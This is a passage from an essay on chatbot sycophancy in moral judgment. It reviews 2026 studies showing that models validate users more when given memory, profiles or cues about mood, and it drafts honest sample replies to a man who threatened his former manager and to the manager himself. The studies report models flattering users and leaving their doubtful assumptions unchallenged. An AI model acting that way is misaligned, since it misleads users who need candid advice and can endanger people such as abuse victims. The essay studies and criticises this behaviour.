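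This is good evidence that the models tested were favoring their users. A model that refused on principle to blame people would also refuse to blame strangers, and it wouldn't say that anyone deserves praise. A model isn't following hard incompatibilism if it tells one user that nobody deserves blame and tells another that they deserve all the credit for a promotion.

### Sad users, long memories and training

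Models criticize even less when a person in their place would feel sorry for the user. Li and colleagues told the models that the user had recently been in a certain mood. Compared with no information about mood, the share of critical judgments that the models dropped was on average 13 points higher for loneliness and 10 points higher for distress. It was also 8 points higher for joy, so sympathy can't be the whole explanation. When the user gave an opinion instead of describing a quarrel, the models often responded to bad moods by avoiding the question.

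Remembering a user can have a similar effect. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 American students and used them when asking five models for personal advice. Adding a user profile condensed from these conversations increased excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. The profiles had no significant effect on GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

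Agreeing with a user isn't always a fault, as the driver's case shows, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. By this stricter measure, placing a profile directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models. Adding a conversation with a different person also increased it, so the models weren't just learning what this user wanted to hear. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) finds that how personal information affects a model's independence depends on the model's role.

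For Daniel, this means a chatbot that remembers his childhood, his dismissal and his sleepless week may have the best explanation of the threats and also be the least likely to criticize them. The chatbot may also soften its verdict if he disputes it. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models arguments against their own answers to 78 moral dilemmas. On a seven-point scale, the models often shifted their answers by one or two points but hardly ever by four or more. Daniel might therefore find it easier to persuade a chatbot to change "entirely wrong" to "mostly wrong" than to persuade it that he did nothing wrong.

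Many researchers blame sycophancy on the stage of training in which models learn from people's preferences between answers. *ELEPHANT* found that the preferred answers in such data were more validating than the rejected ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the difference was small and often greatest where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. In one, Tülu 3, the rate of social sycophancy was 47.5% after training to predict text, 74.5% after training on example answers, and 73.7% after training on preferences. The other two followed much the same pattern. Larger commercial models may differ, but these results suggest that a developer who wants an honest adviser has to check the example answers as well as the preferences.

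### What developers ask for

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models warns against "lecturing or moralizing when no one asked". It also says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", so Claude can choose compassionate wording but not mislead anyone. OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. The new version is built on five values, including "honesty and transparency", "human agency" and "care", and relies more on the model's judgment in situations that instructions don't cover.

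The warning against moralizing is mainly about whether the model has the standing to criticize, since an unprompted rebuke can be meddling. But if Daniel asks whether he did wrong, he has invited an answer, and honesty requires the model to say what it thinks. A user may also want only to be heard for a while, and the model can respect that choice as long as it doesn't pretend to approve of what the user did.

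This guidance doesn't depend on a theory of free will. A compatibilist can follow it by telling Daniel that he is to blame, and a hard incompatibilist by telling him that he acted wrongly and needs to put it right. But if Daniel asked whether he deserved to suffer, Smilansky's advice would require the chatbot to evade the question. The guidance demands honesty, so the chatbot would have to tell him that philosophers disagree and explain why.

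### A reply to Daniel

Suppose Daniel writes that the other users had attacked him all week, that he had barely slept, and that he had always managed to stop himself before. He asks whether what he did was really so bad. A chatbot could answer:

> Yes, it was. You threatened a man to frighten him, and he can't know whether you meant it. The pile-on helps explain why you were so angry, and a week without sleep probably made it harder to stop. But he didn't cause the pile-on, and you knew what the posts would do to him. You've stopped yourself before. What was different last night? I'd ask the moderators to take the posts down. I wouldn't write to him yourself today, because even an apology could scare him. You could ask the forum to tell him that you were wrong and won't come near him. If you still feel like hurting him, I urge you to call a crisis line or someone you trust now, before you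 do anything else.

A compatibilist would approve of how the chatbot treats the pile-on as a motive, the lost sleep as mitigation, and Daniel's earlier restraint as evidence that he could have stopped. Its question about what was different could bring out facts that change the verdict. If Daniel said he didn't remember typing the posts, for example, the chatbot would have to reconsider.

A hard incompatibilist could send the same reply, because it doesn't say that Daniel deserves to suffer. It asks for his reasons, protects the manager and begins to repair the harm. Pereboom gives these same aims to blame that doesn't depend on desert. A hard incompatibilist would object to adding "You should be ashamed of yourself", which might also make Daniel stop reading. The chatbot can hold him responsible without hostility, as Pickard's clinicians do with their patients.

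The two would disagree if Daniel wrote back that he felt terrible and asked whether he deserved to. Many compatibilists would say that he deserves some guilt. A hard incompatibilist would say that guilt is useful only if it helps him change. The chatbot could explain both views and add that, on either one, feeling terrible is no substitute for making amends.

Daniel might also go too far the other way and write that he is a violent person, like the parent who abused him, and always will be. A sycophantic model could easily agree. *ELEPHANT* tested models on 3,777 statements that rested on doubtful assumptions, and the models left the assumption unchallenged in 86% of cases. A better answer would remind Daniel of the times he stopped himself. Those times make him more to blame for the threats, but they are also his best reason to think he can avoid making any more.

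### A reply to the manager

Suppose a mutual friend has told the manager about Daniel's childhood, and he asks the chatbot whether he is wrong to be so angry with someone who has suffered that much. (If the chatbot knew about the abuse only from its conversations with Daniel, it should not mention it.) It could reply:

> No. He set out to frighten you, and your anger makes sense. What happened to him as a child may help explain why losing his job hit him so hard, but it doesn't make the threats acceptable, and nothing you've told me shows that he couldn't have held back. You can feel sorry for him and still be angry. You don't owe him forgiveness, a conversation or a reply, and you don't have to understand him before you protect yourself. I'd keep copies of the posts and report them to the forum. If you think he might act on the threats, I'd call the police.

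The reply to the manager passes the test of even-handed excuse because it agrees with what the chatbot told Daniel. The chatbot tells both men that the threats were wrong, that Daniel's troubles partly explain them and that there is no sign of a full excuse. It should hold the manager to the same standard. If he asked whether he had dismissed Daniel unfairly, the chatbot should answer just as frankly, and his fear of Daniel would not excuse an unfair dismissal.

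A compatibilist would care most about the sentence on holding back, which leaves room for evidence that the abuse damaged Daniel's self-control without treating the abuse alone as proof. A hard incompatibilist like Pereboom, who prefers protest to anger, might be uneasy about "your anger makes sense". But that phrase means only that the anger is understandable, not that Daniel should suffer. Pressing a frightened man to give up his anger because of a disputed theory would not be a good way to look after him.

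Explaining Daniel to the manager he threatened carries a more serious danger, because a detailed and sympathetic account of someone's childhood can sound like a request to forgive them, especially from a system that seems neutral. The manager can ignore that request fairly easily because he doesn't live with Daniel, but a woman whose husband hits her may not be able to. If she asks a chatbot why he does it and it describes how his father beat him, she may take that as a reason to stay and be patient. Even if the explanation is accurate, the same history could mean that he is likely to hit her again.

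Sycophancy makes this worse, even though it is supposed to favor the user. Suppose she writes that he can't help being violent after such a childhood, and that she ought to stop provoking him. A model that accepts her description will excuse him and blame her. For her sake, an honest adviser has to disagree and tell her that she isn't responsible for his violence and that his childhood doesn't show that he can't stop. If he controls himself with his boss and his friends, that is strong evidence that he can stop.

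So the chatbot should deal with her safety first, and discuss his history only if she wants to. It should also tell her plainly that she can understand why he is violent without forgiving him, and that she can forgive him and still leave.
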